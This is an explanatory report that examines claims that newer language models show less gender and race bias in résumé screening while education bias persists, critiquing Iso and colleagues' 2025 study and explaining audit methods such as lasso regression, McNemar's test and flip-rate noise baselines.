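# Whether newer language models have reduced gender and race bias in hiring while education bias persists

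## What is meant by explicit and implicit bias in résumé screening?

Résumé screening is the stage of hiring when an employer uses written applications to decide which candidates get a phone screen or an interview. Recruiters have traditionally read the applications themselves, but some employers now use large language models for part of this work. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict and produce language from very large collections of text.

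The text used to train language models carries the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Hiring data can pass on prejudice too. Amazon trained a hiring tool on the records of a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women". Amazon later abandoned it. The legal stakes have also grown: in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

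Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* that recent models had reduced biases tied to "explicit attributes like gender and race", while "implicit biases concerning educational background" remained significant. Whether that is right depends partly on what a screening model does, what human employers do with the same applications, and what "explicit" and "implicit" mean here.

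### How a language model screens a résumé

A user, or software acting for them, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a job description and the text of an application. The software then extracts a verdict from the model's reply. Iso and colleagues asked for a score from 1 (a poor match) to 10 (an excellent one). Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a one-word "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone screen. Their prompt cast the model as a human-resources manager and included the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, along with a candidate's education and work history. They set the "temperature", which controls randomness in the output, to zero so that the same application should always get the same answer.

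An employer may also use a model to rank applicants, either by showing it several at once and asking for an order or by having it score each one separately and sorting the scores. Screening also overlaps with other judgments about an applicant. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs in order and write a short rationale.

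What a test can detect depends on whether the model gives a score, a yes-or-no answer or a ranking. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 5. If changing the name on a résumé lowers its score from 8 to 7, the candidate still gets an interview, but a drop from 6 to 5 would rule them out. A yes-or-no answer shows only changes that cross whatever threshold the model uses, and a ranking without ties forces the model to put one of two equally qualified people first. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different amounts of bias and both be correct.

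### The correspondence audit and the human baseline

The standard way to test a screener is a correspondence audit, a method older than language models. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that match in everything relevant to the job and differ in one signal, usually the name, and then count the replies. Because the researchers assign names at random, a difference in replies that is too large to be due to chance must come from the name.

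The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, the two economists sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a White name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with an African-American name needed to send about 15. A better résumé also helped applicants with White names more than those with African-American names. The study found little evidence that employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests.

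Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share that advances, was 2.1 percentage points.

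Much of the contrast between a gap of 2.1 points and "50 percent more callbacks" comes from different base rates. Gao and colleagues give the older gap as about 3.2 points on a base of 6.5 percent, or about half of the base. Employers in the newer experiment replied nearly three times as often, so its gap of 2.1 points is only 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names. Kline and colleagues cite two other recent experiments with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points. The human results are therefore fairly close together when measured in points, and points are the safer unit for comparing them with a model whose rate of "yes" answers is far higher or lower than an employer's.

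Keita and colleagues quote the 2022 result as 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues quote 1.6, which they describe as the gap left after controlling for each combination of employer and occupation. The 2.1 figure matches the original article. It is the average difference in the chance of contact between Black and White names, from a regression that also controls for the other details the experimenters varied and for the region and timing of the application. The article reports no 1.6-point gap with controls for employer and occupation. Its closest analysis, which separates the influence of the employer from that of the job title, has a mean gap of 1.96 points. Such controls should not change the gap much, since both names in a pair went to the same job at the same company.

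Numbers close to 1.6 do appear in the article and its appendix, attached to other quantities:

- One estimate of how widely the racial gap varies between companies is a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. It describes spread, not an average.
- The gap is 1.6 points for one particular kind of application: a male name, an age under 40, no associate degree, and no club or pronouns listed, sent in the first wave of the experiment.
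- A statistical model of the whole distribution of companies implies an average gap of 1.64 points when it allows for the possibility that some of them favour Black applicants.

Only the last of these figures averages gaps within companies, and it does not control for occupation. Gao and colleagues report a gap of 2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and say it exceeds the human gap. However, the model's gap matches the human one if the 2.1-point figure is used.

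The human baseline for gender bias averages almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between companies of 2.7 points. A model could also average zero while preferring women for some jobs and men for others.

This baseline covers only entry-level jobs at some of the largest employers in the United States, and it stops at first contact, so it misses any discrimination at the interview. It is also not purely human, since 83 of the 108 companies took applications through an outside provider's platform, and such providers often advertise automated screening. However, racial gaps varied much less between platforms than between companies, and Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

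### Three meanings of explicit and implicit

In the plainest usage, an attribute is explicit if the application states it and implicit if the reader has to infer it. Keita and colleagues built résumés containing both kinds of cue. "Mr." or "she/her" states a gender. Membership of a society for Black engineers only suggests a race, and a second language may suggest an ethnic background. Details that let a reader infer race or gender without stating it are proxies.

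A name such as "Lakisha" on a résumé hints at the applicant's race but does not state it. The hint can be very strong. Kline and colleagues expanded the 2004 list with first names for which more than 90 percent of holders belonged to the intended race. They also found no detectable difference in contact rates between first names within the same race and gender group, which suggests that employers responded to the group rather than to particular names such as "Latoya" or "Tamika". However, a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship.

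Psychologists instead apply the terms to the person making the decision. Explicit bias is bias that people admit to when asked, while implicit bias shows up only in their behavior or in indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces with words. Similarly, a language model may reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly but still act on it when choosing between two applicants. Keita and colleagues cite work that found this pattern. By this definition, a correspondence audit can measure only implicit bias, whichever detail it varies, because it records decisions and doesn't ask for opinions. A preference for famous universities might be more explicit than gender or race bias, since a model would be less likely to deny it.

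Iso and colleagues follow neither convention. They call gender and race explicit, though their experiment conveyed both only through names, and they call educational background implicit, though the résumé states the name of the college. Their labels are reversed if the terms describe what is stated on the résumé, and under the psychologists' distinction everything they measured was implicit.

The paper's usage makes more sense if "explicit" refers to bias on attributes that everyone knows to be off limits, and "implicit" to favouritism that attracts less notice. This is a charitable reading, which the paper does not spell out. US law makes a similar distinction, since Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but does not list the applicant's university.

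Naming the résumé detail that changes is clearer than calling a bias explicit or implicit. A name effect is the change in a model's assessment when only the candidate's name differs, and with it the perceived race or gender. A school effect is the change when only the college or university differs. Neither term implies that the effect is hidden or unfair.

### What a line about a school conveys

The signals in "education" also need to be separated, because one line of a résumé can carry several. For example, "BA, Spelman College" gives the level of the degree and names an institution with a certain reputation. Because Spelman is a women's college and a historically Black college or university (HBCU), the line also indicates that the applicant is very probably a Black woman, even if the employer has removed the applicant's name.

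A degree's level, a school's prestige and a school's link to a racial group or to one sex raise different questions. Jobs often require a certain level of degree, so a screener that ignored it would screen badly. People disagree about how much prestige should count, and human recruiters also give it weight. Scoring a candidate lower because of the school's link to a group would still be race or sex discrimination.

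The audits of human employers provide little evidence about most of this. Kline and colleagues gave roughly half of their applicants an associate degree, a two-year qualification, from a community college in the same state as the job. It raised the contact rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a degree-level effect, a change in the verdict when only the level of the degree differs, and it was measured for jobs that did not require a bachelor's degree. It doesn't show how the same employers would have treated a graduate of Harvard or of Howard, a well-known HBCU.

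Iso and colleagues replaced the college on each résumé with one from the Ivy League, an HBCU, a women's college or a lesser-known college. Replacing an Ivy League university with a lesser-known college mainly changes prestige. Replacing it with an HBCU also changes the résumé's link to a racial group, so a lower score could reflect bias about prestige, racial bias or both. The paper sometimes describes all this as bias about "educational attainment", but that term ordinarily means the level of the degree, which stays the same when only the college changes.

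### The claim to be tested

Without the two adjectives, the conclusion of Iso and colleagues comes to three statements, and any of them could be true without the others.

Name effects fell, meaning that they moved towards zero. A shift in favour of a previously disfavoured group does not necessarily count as a fall. If an older model preferred White names by two points and its successor prefers Black names by two points, the old bias has gone but the name matters as much as before.

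School effects remain, but they could be shrinking, and they could be larger or smaller than the effect of an applicant's name in the same model. A claim that education bias persists also needs to specify which school signal it means, since a model's ratings might depend on a college's prestige but not on whether it is historically Black.

The pattern holds across the model generations tested. Iso and colleagues compared twelve models from four families, but the newest, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. For the claim to hold in general, successive models from different companies would have to show weak name effects and lasting school effects on tasks other than the 1-to-10 scoring that produced the original result.

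## What did the 2025 study that made the claim find?

Iso and three colleagues at Megagon Labs presented their paper in April 2025 in the industry track of NAACL, a major conference on language technology. They tested whether each model could tell a suitable candidate from an unsuitable one, and whether its scores changed when they altered the name or the school on the résumé. Employers need both tests because a model that scores at random is useless even if it treats every group alike.

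### How the authors built the test

The authors started with pairs of real job descriptions and real résumés, each already labeled by whether the candidate matched the job. They sorted the jobs into 40 occupations, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics categories, and randomly drew five matching and five non-matching pairs for each occupation. They then made 80 versions of each of these 400 pairs by changing the name and the school, and had 12 models score every version from 1 to 10, which produced 384,000 scores.

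The number of different candidates is much smaller. A finding about one occupation comes from at most ten résumés, which each model scored 80 times. Rescoring a résumé under other names measures precisely how a model treats that résumé, but gives much less information about how it would treat other people in the same occupation.

The exact source of the pairs is unclear. The authors call it the "Machamp job-resume dataset", describe it as proprietary, and cite *Machamp* (Wang, Li and Hirota, 2021), which introduced a benchmark for matching database records. The benchmark's seven public datasets cover restaurants, academic citations, books, films and products sold online, and none of them contains a résumé.

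A better candidate is the dataset that *Machop* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) described a year later. It comes from the same laboratory and contains 2,000 pairs of jobs and résumés from the job platform Indeed, covering six months of the US market in 2019 and 2020. Experts judged 600 of the pairs to be matches. The résumés store the school's name in its own field, which would make it easy to replace. Iso and colleagues do not cite this paper, so the link is a guess.

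If the guess is right, a "match" means that an expert thought the candidate was qualified, not that anyone hired them. The unmatched pairs could also be fairly difficult. Wang and colleagues used keywords in job titles to select pairs for labelling, so a candidate could share a title with the job and still fail to match. In their example, a nurse practitioner has the right degree and certificates for a post in neonatal intensive care but lacks the required experience.

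The 12 models came from four families:

- GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, from OpenAI.
- Four generations of LLaMA, from Meta, each with 65 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).
- Three versions of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, with 7 billion parameters.
- Two versions of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, with 34 billion parameters.

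The Mistral models are about a tenth the size of the LLaMA models, so any difference between the two families could be due to size rather than how carefully each company dealt with bias.

### What the authors counted as bias

For each model, Iso and colleagues estimated how gender, race and type of school affected the scores using a lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They concluded that an attribute influenced the model if any of its coefficients was not zero. Their main chart shows the percentage of the 40 occupations in which this happened, so each occupation accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

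This percentage measures how common an effect is, not how large it is. An occupation where women score 0.01 points lower counts as much as one where they score a full point lower. The chart's caption calls the effects "statistically significant", but the procedure in the paper includes no significance test. Whether a coefficient is nonzero depends on the strength of the lasso's penalty, which the authors do not report.

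The percentages also depend on how many coefficients each attribute has. Gender has one, comparing women with men. Race has three, comparing Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates with White ones, so it has more chances to show an effect in any given occupation. School type would also have three if it was coded the same way. In that case, the percentages for race and school can be fairly compared, but the percentage for gender will tend to be lower simply because gender has fewer coefficients.

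### Accuracy, names and schools across the 12 models

The study measured accuracy with ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matched pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmatched one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.0. GPT-3.5-turbo reached about 0.80, while LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, the first Yi model and the first Mistral version were all close to 0.50. The newer LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, Yi-1.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o all reached about 0.90. Mistral rose to about 0.80 in its second version but fell back in its third.

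LLaMA-1 had the most widespread name effects the authors describe. Its scores varied with gender in about 60 percent of the 40 occupations and with race in about 80 percent. Later LLaMA models showed almost as little bias as the GPT-4 models, and Yi-1.5 improved on its predecessor. Mistral's third version still showed both gender and race effects. The authors found no clear sign of gender or race bias in any GPT model, including GPT-3.5-turbo, although Gao and colleagues later measured a racial gap in that model.

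The study found that school effects were more common than name effects. Name effects mostly became less common over time, and so did school effects in most models. The abstract leaves out the decline in school effects, so someone who read only the abstract might think that education bias had stayed the same while gender and race bias fell.

The main exception is LLaMA-3.1. School effects appeared in about 20 percent of occupations for LLaMA-3 (roughly 8 of 40) and about 40 percent for LLaMA-3.1 (roughly 16 of 40). The authors call this an anomaly and treat it as a warning that an update can bring back a bias. The increase could also be partly due to chance. If the occupations were independent draws, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard. The authors do not report repeating the comparison on new résumés.

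### How large the effects were, and whom they favoured

Two tables in the paper give average coefficients for groups of occupations. The coefficients can be read as points on the 1-to-10 scale. The authors grouped occupations as male-dominated, balanced or female-dominated for the gender and women's college coefficients. They used a different grouping for the race and HBCU coefficients, based on whether White workers are overrepresented, proportionately represented or underrepresented.

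The best recent models, LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, each have a coefficient of zero in all 12 entries for the gender and race effects of names. Positive and negative effects in different occupations could cancel out, but they are very unlikely to do so 12 times in each of four models, so the lasso must have set these effects to zero in practically every occupation. Yi-1.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo each have one nonzero entry, both smaller than 0.01 points.

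LLaMA-1 had much larger effects. In occupations where White workers are underrepresented, it scored Hispanic candidates 0.31 points higher than White candidates, Black candidates 0.12 points higher, and Asian candidates 0.24 points lower.

Mistral's first two versions gave Asian candidates lower scores than White ones in all three groups of occupations, by up to 0.07 points. This had mostly reversed in the third version, with Asian candidates scoring higher in two of the three groups. Nearly all of the remaining effects in that version favoured women or candidates from racial minorities. The authors are right that Mistral was still biased, since a candidate's name still affected the score, but it no longer showed the pattern that worries most critics of automated hiring.

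For schools, the tables compare graduates of women's colleges and HBCUs with Ivy League graduates. A positive number means the Ivy League graduate scored lower.

| Model | Women's college, male-dominated jobs | Women's college, balanced jobs | Women's college, female-dominated jobs | HBCU, White workers overrepresented | HBCU, White workers proportionate | HBCU, White workers underrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
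| LLaMA-1 | 0.0602 | 0.2216 | 0.1736 | 0.2062 | 0.4625 | 0.0935 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0 | −0.0167 | −0.0130 | 0 | 0 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | −0.0030 | −0.0341 | −0.0060 | 0.0219 | 0 | 0.0311 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.0292 | 0.0886 | −0.1021 | 0.1865 | 0.1250 | −0.0035 |
| Yi-1.5 | −0.0322 | −0.0045 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0286 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.0114 | −0.0182 | −0.0093 | 0 | 0 | −0.0058 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0081 |
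| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.0097 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LLaMA-3.1's school effects doubled, yet its largest coefficient is about 0.03 points. If the model gives whole-number scores, that is equivalent to taking one point off about three résumés in every hundred. It slightly favours the Ivy League over women's colleges, but HBCUs over the Ivy League. GPT-4o's only nonzero coefficient is a preference of about 0.01 points for graduates of women's colleges in female-dominated jobs.

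These averages could conceal larger effects in particular occupations. If 13 of the 40 occupations are balanced, for example, LLaMA-3.1's average of −0.0341 for women's colleges could come from one occupation with a coefficient of about −0.44 and twelve with coefficients of zero. A lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so the underlying differences are probably somewhat larger than the published ones. Coefficients for individual occupations would settle how much this matters, but the authors do not publish them.

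A bigger gap is that the tables have no coefficients for the four lesser-known colleges: the University of Central Arkansas, Western Carolina University, Eastern Michigan University and Southern Illinois University. Comparing them with Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia would be the most direct test of whether a model rewards prestige. The published numbers don't show whether an effect for these colleges accounts for many of the 16 occupations in which LLaMA-3.1 responded to the school, or whether it is as small as the others.

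The study's commentary does not always match its tables. It says LLaMA-1 tended to favour women in female-dominated occupations, but the model's coefficient there is 0.004, compared with 0.121 in balanced ones. It describes Yi-1.5 as slightly favouring women in female-dominated roles, although all three of that model's gender coefficients are zero. The description would fit the older Yi model. The study also credits LLaMA-1 with mitigating gender and race bias because it favoured graduates of women's colleges and HBCUs, but treats LLaMA-3.1's school effects as significant bias, even though they are far smaller and some are in the same direction. The study counts any effect that survives the lasso as a bias, so by its own rule LLaMA-1 has the more serious problem.

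### Problems with the names

The authors generated the names with Faker, a free software library that produces made-up personal details. They used its regional settings for the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico, South Africa (in Zulu), Ghana (in Twi), Japan and China. An appendix lists five male and five female names for each of the eight settings, or 80 in all.

Many of these names are listed under the wrong gender. The male names for Mexico include Lucía Briseño Trejo and Blanca Toledo, and the female names include Rodrigo Irizarry Concepción and Dr. Renato Maestas. The male names for Ghana include Joanna, Constance and Karen, and four of the five female names are men's names (Aaron, Benjamin, Kwasi and Kwaku). At least 12 of the 20 names for these two countries are clearly under the wrong gender, and two more, such as "David Linda", combine a man's name with a woman's.

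The software probably caused the problem with the Mexican names. In an older edition of Faker's *Locale es_MX*, the documentation page for the Mexican setting, the commands for male and female names return the same mixed list, which includes both Lucía Arevalo and Jorge Vergara. In a newer edition, the two commands return separate lists. That edition also gives "Sr(a).", roughly "Mr/Mrs", as a prefix for names of unspecified gender. One of the study's female names is "Sr(a). Eugenio Rico", which no real applicant would put on a résumé.

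Errors like these make gender bias look smaller than it is. If each model saw all 80 names equally often, and the other labels are correct, then 5 of the 40 "male" names belong to women and 7 of the 40 "female" names belong to men. The comparison would show only about 70 percent of any real gap between men and women, and the lasso would be more likely to drop this smaller gap. That could hide a small gap in GPT-4o or LLaMA-3, but not a large one.

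The race results can't show how these models treat a Black American applicant called Lakisha or Jamal. The paper's racial categories include "Black or African American", but the only names that could stand for Black candidates are Zulu and Twi. The list has no counterpart to the distinctively African American names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. A name like Bhekisisa Nonduma may suggest that the candidate grew up in South Africa, so a model's response could reflect assumptions about nationality, work permits or first language. The study does provide some evidence that the better recent models did not mark candidates down for having an African name.

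Four of the 80 names also begin with "Dr.", including three of the 20 Zulu and Twi names and none of the British, American, Japanese or Chinese names. A model that scored candidates higher for a doctorate would therefore raise the Black candidates' scores a little for a reason unrelated to race, which could offset a small racial penalty.

### Problems with the schools and the prompt

It isn't clear how the authors combined names and schools. Their overview figure lists two genders, eight regional settings and four types of school, which would make 64 versions of each pair, not 80. There are 80 names, so combining each name with every type of school would give 320 versions, and combining each with all 16 individual schools would give 1,280. The authors may have used each name once, with one school attached, or they may have kept the original school as a fifth option, since two genders, eight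 regions and five school options make 80.

The choice affects how far the school results can be trusted. The regression could separate the effects of school and name if every type of school appeared equally often with every group of names. But if each name appeared only once, some schools may by chance have been paired mostly with particular names, and part of the apparent school effect could come from the names.

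Mixing names and schools without restriction would also produce some implausible candidates. The women's colleges in the study are Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr and Mount Holyoke, and the HBCUs include Spelman and the men's college Morehouse. Some résumés would have described a Mark who graduated from Wellesley or a Theresa who graduated from Morehouse, unless the authors excluded such pairings. A résumé could also list a subject the school doesn't teach, such as nursing at Princeton, which has no nursing school. A model might score these résumés lower because their details don't fit together, even if it isn't biased against the college. The paper does not mention any check for such mismatches.

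The prompt's wording is a more basic problem for the comparison between names and schools. The authors asked each model to rate how well the résumé fitted the job and listed what it should take into account, beginning with "educational background", followed by work experience and technical skills. They did not ask it to consider the candidate's name. A model that ignored names and gave some weight to schools was arguably following its instructions.

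"Educational background" in the prompt could mean only the degree and subject, which the authors did not vary, or it could also include the institution. Under the narrower reading, a careful recruiter with the same instructions might not give extra points for Harvard. The authors could have tested how much the phrase mattered by running the same résumés without it, or with an instruction to disregard the institution. They used only one prompt because they wanted to study the models' default behaviour, and they left other prompting methods to future work.

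### How much of the headline survives

Iso and colleagues acknowledge that artificial changes to résumés may not capture the variety of real applications. They also note that they covered only English-language documents and the US job market, and did not look at age, disability or socioeconomic status. They could not share their data because the résumés contain sensitive information, but they planned to release a synthetic dataset modelled on it. They do not discuss the names listed under the wrong gender, the missing coefficients or the wording of the prompt.

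LLaMA-3, LLaMA-3.1, Yi-1.5 and the GPT-4 models showed little gender or race bias with the names and scoring task used in this study. The evidence that such bias has fallen is weaker, because it depends mainly on comparisons with LLaMA-1 and the first Yi model, which were barely better than guessing at telling qualified candidates from unqualified ones. When a model's scores have so little to do with qualifications, irrelevant details and noise can influence them more. The drop in name effects may therefore be mostly a by-product of models getting better at assessing résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only early model that could do the task reasonably well, already showed almost no name effects.

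The results also support ranking education above gender and race. LLaMA-3.1 shows effects in five of the six table entries for schools and none of the 12 for names. LLaMA-3, Yi-1.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o follow the same pattern, though in each of the two GPT-4 models it depends on a single entry. Flaws in the name list are unlikely to explain the pattern, because they would have to hide effects in all five models.

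The word "significant" is much harder to defend. The average school effects that the authors reported for these five models are all below 0.04 points on a 10-point scale. Effects that small would rarely change who gets an interview, unless an employer ranks many nearly identical applicants or the averages hide large effects in a few occupations. The effects also don't consistently favour the more famous institutions.

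The authors recommend that employers test each new version of a model before relying on it, using résumés and jobs like their own. This advice is sounder than their headline claim. Mistral became less accurate between its second and third versions, and LLaMA-3.1 responded to schools in more occupations than LLaMA-3 did. An employer who had tested only the earlier version of either model would have missed the change.

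## How is the effect of a name or a school measured?

In an audit, a language model makes thousands of judgments about résumés that differ in a name, a school or some other detail. Researchers commonly measure bias in these judgments in four ways: a lasso on scores, McNemar's test on paired yes-or-no decisions, a flip rate, and ordinary regression on a full factorial design. The choice of method can determine whether the same judgments look biased.

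### Lasso on scores

An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make its squared prediction errors as small as possible. The lasso, which Iso and colleagues used, adds a penalty proportional to the size of each coefficient. With one yes/no variable, such as whether the name on the résumé is a woman's, it minimises

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − α − βxᵢ)² + λ|β|

Here n is the number of scores, yᵢ is a score, xᵢ is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, α is the intercept, β is the gender coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

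Suppose a share p of the résumés carry a woman's name, and those résumés score b points higher on average. An ordinary regression would report b. In the lasso, lowering β below b adds ½p(1 − p)(b − β)² to the error term but reduces the penalty. The best trade-off comes where p(1 − p)(b − β) = λ, so the lasso reports

β = b − λ / (p(1 − p)), or zero if that is negative.

With λ = 0.02 and p = 0.5, the penalty shrinks each gap by 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 points. A true gap of 0.07 is estimated as zero, and a gap of 0.10 as 0.02. Halving the penalty would raise these estimates to 0.03 and 0.06, while a penalty of 1 would reduce every gap smaller than 4 points to zero. Iso and colleagues do not report their penalty, so readers can't calculate the original gaps from the published coefficients.

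A variable that survives the penalty isn't necessarily statistically significant, because the lasso doesn't test whether a gap could be due to chance. Suppose an occupation has 800 scores, half of them under women's names, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point. Even if gender has no effect, the measured gap will exceed 0.08 points in either direction about a quarter of the time. Across 40 occupations, that would produce about ten apparent cases of gender bias. If the standard deviation were only 0.3 points, there would almost never be even one such case.

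An ordinary significance test on the variables the lasso keeps gives unreliable p-values, because the selection step already favours variables that look significant. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) explains this and derives confidence intervals that account for the selection. *Post-Selection Inference for Sparse Estimation* (2023) makes the same point and adds that a larger penalty λ leaves fewer variables in the model.

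The number of categories also matters, because school type has three coefficients that could survive by chance and gender has only one. If each coefficient had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving on noise alone, gender would show a false effect 10 percent of the time and school type would show at least one 27 percent of the time.

The lasso can also miss real effects. Suppose each of the four types of school appears on a quarter of the résumés, the Ivy League is the baseline, and λ is again 0.02. If only the HBCU graduates score differently from everyone else, the lasso will detect any gap above about 0.11 points. But if Ivy League graduates score higher than all three other groups, the gap has to exceed 0.32 points, because describing that preference takes three coefficients and the lasso penalises each one. A simple preference for prestige is therefore the hardest pattern to detect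 with this coding. The tables in Iso and colleagues' paper use the Ivy League as the baseline, so their method could have missed some prestige effects while also picking up some false ones.

### McNemar's test on paired decisions

When a model answers "yes" or "no" to two versions of the same application, most pairs get the same answer twice and reveal nothing about the name. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different answers. Let W be the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the White name advances, B the number in which only the candidate with the Black name does, and N the total number of pairs. Then

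callback gap = (W − B) / N

χ² = (|W − B| − 1)² / (W + B)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs of the first kind and 443 of the second, out of 24,024. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The test statistic is (510 − 1)²/(953 + 443), or about 185.6, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers.

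If the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favour either candidate. About 698 would then favour the White name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count was 953, more than 13 standard deviations higher.

The test assumes the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, which might have made the result look more certain than it was. So they also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and got a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. An interval calculated from the counts alone is the same to two decimal places, so grouping the pairs by posting made no practical difference.

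The test statistic reflects both the number of pairs and the size of the gap, so with enough pairs even a trivial gap can produce a very large, statistically significant value. The test also can't detect a name effect that never changes the model's decision. And because the gap depends only on the difference between W and B, large effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Flip rates and the need for a noise baseline

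A flip rate counts every changed decision, whichever way it changes:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

Here f is the model's decision, xᵢ is the original application, xᵢ′ is the altered one, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. For paired yes-or-no decisions, the formula equals (W + B)/N.

If changing the name on 100 applications turns six acceptances into rejections and six rejections into acceptances, the callback gap is zero but the flip rate is 12 percent. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, showed nearly the same pattern in Gao and colleagues' audit. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421, a gap of 0.16 percentage points in favour of Black names. Yet its flip rate was 11.7 percent, twice that of GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a much larger gap.

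Language models often give different answers to an identical question, so some of these decisions could have flipped without any change of name. The 11.7 percent flip rate therefore doesn't by itself show how often race decided the outcome. It needs to be compared with a noise baseline, which is the rate at which decisions change when nothing relevant has changed.

The best evidence on such baselines comes from medicine. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave six models the same 16 invented patient cases. Depending on the model, two answers to the same case contradicted each other between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of the time. For their main model, the rate also varied by decision, from 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. These rates don't apply to hiring, but the variation suggests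 that an auditor can't use a baseline measured on another model or another kind of decision.

The paper also shows how noise and a real effect combine in the flip rate. If a model accepts a candidate with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the noise rate. When the name changes the acceptance probability by δ, the expected flip rate is the average of the noise rates under the two names, plus δ².

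Even a large effect is hard to see in the flip rate, because the excess over the average baseline is the square of the difference in acceptance rates. Suppose a model accepts a borderline candidate 50 percent of the time under one name and 60 percent under another. Two runs disagree 50 percent of the time if both use the first name and 48 percent if both use the second, for an average of 49 percent. Two runs with different names disagree 50 percent of the time, only 1 point above that average. An auditor who measured noise only under the first name would find no excess flips, despite the 10-point difference in the candidate's chances. A flip rate no higher than its baseline is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend also testing the direction of the flips, which McNemar's test does.

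Setting the temperature to zero removes much of this noise, but not always all of it. In the same study, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave consistent answers at temperature zero. A model they accessed through an outside company's servers still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons.

Even a model with no randomness may be sensitive to any change in the text. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, checked for randomness by rerunning 500 cases unchanged at temperature zero, and for sensitivity to wording by swapping names within the same race and gender, such as replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Gao and colleagues report neither check, so it's unclear how many of GPT-oss-120b's flips had anything to do with race. In hiring, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found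 that rewriting a résumé without changing the candidate's competence reversed a large share of decisions, even in the models that were best at picking stronger candidates.

A single average baseline can also mislead. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym to estimate that noise alone flips about 5 percent of decisions. But in lending, education and customer service, swapping names changed none of the roughly 110 decisions in each area. If noise flipped 5 percent of decisions there, the chance of no changes in 110 would be about 0.4 percent. The true baseline in these areas must be lower, so a real name effect of 3 or 4 percent could be mistaken for noise.

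Comparing more than two groups can also make a disparity look larger than it is. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores across six groups of names. In an earlier draft, they had compared this spread with the difference between two identical runs, found that it was about 2.4 times as large, and concluded that the disparity was substantial. But the range of six random numbers is, on average, wider than the range of two. Even with no real difference between the groups, the expected ratio is 2.25 for six groups, and it would be about 1.8 for four types of school.

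Changing the name on a résumé can change the outcome even when a model does not consistently favour any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had models summarise résumés under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Two of those models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then scored the candidates. If k of the eight versions pass a cut-off, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible name pairs get different outcomes. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the final, evaluative sentence of Gemma's summaries, it did not consistently favour any group, but 8.8 percent of name pairs fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6 out of 10.

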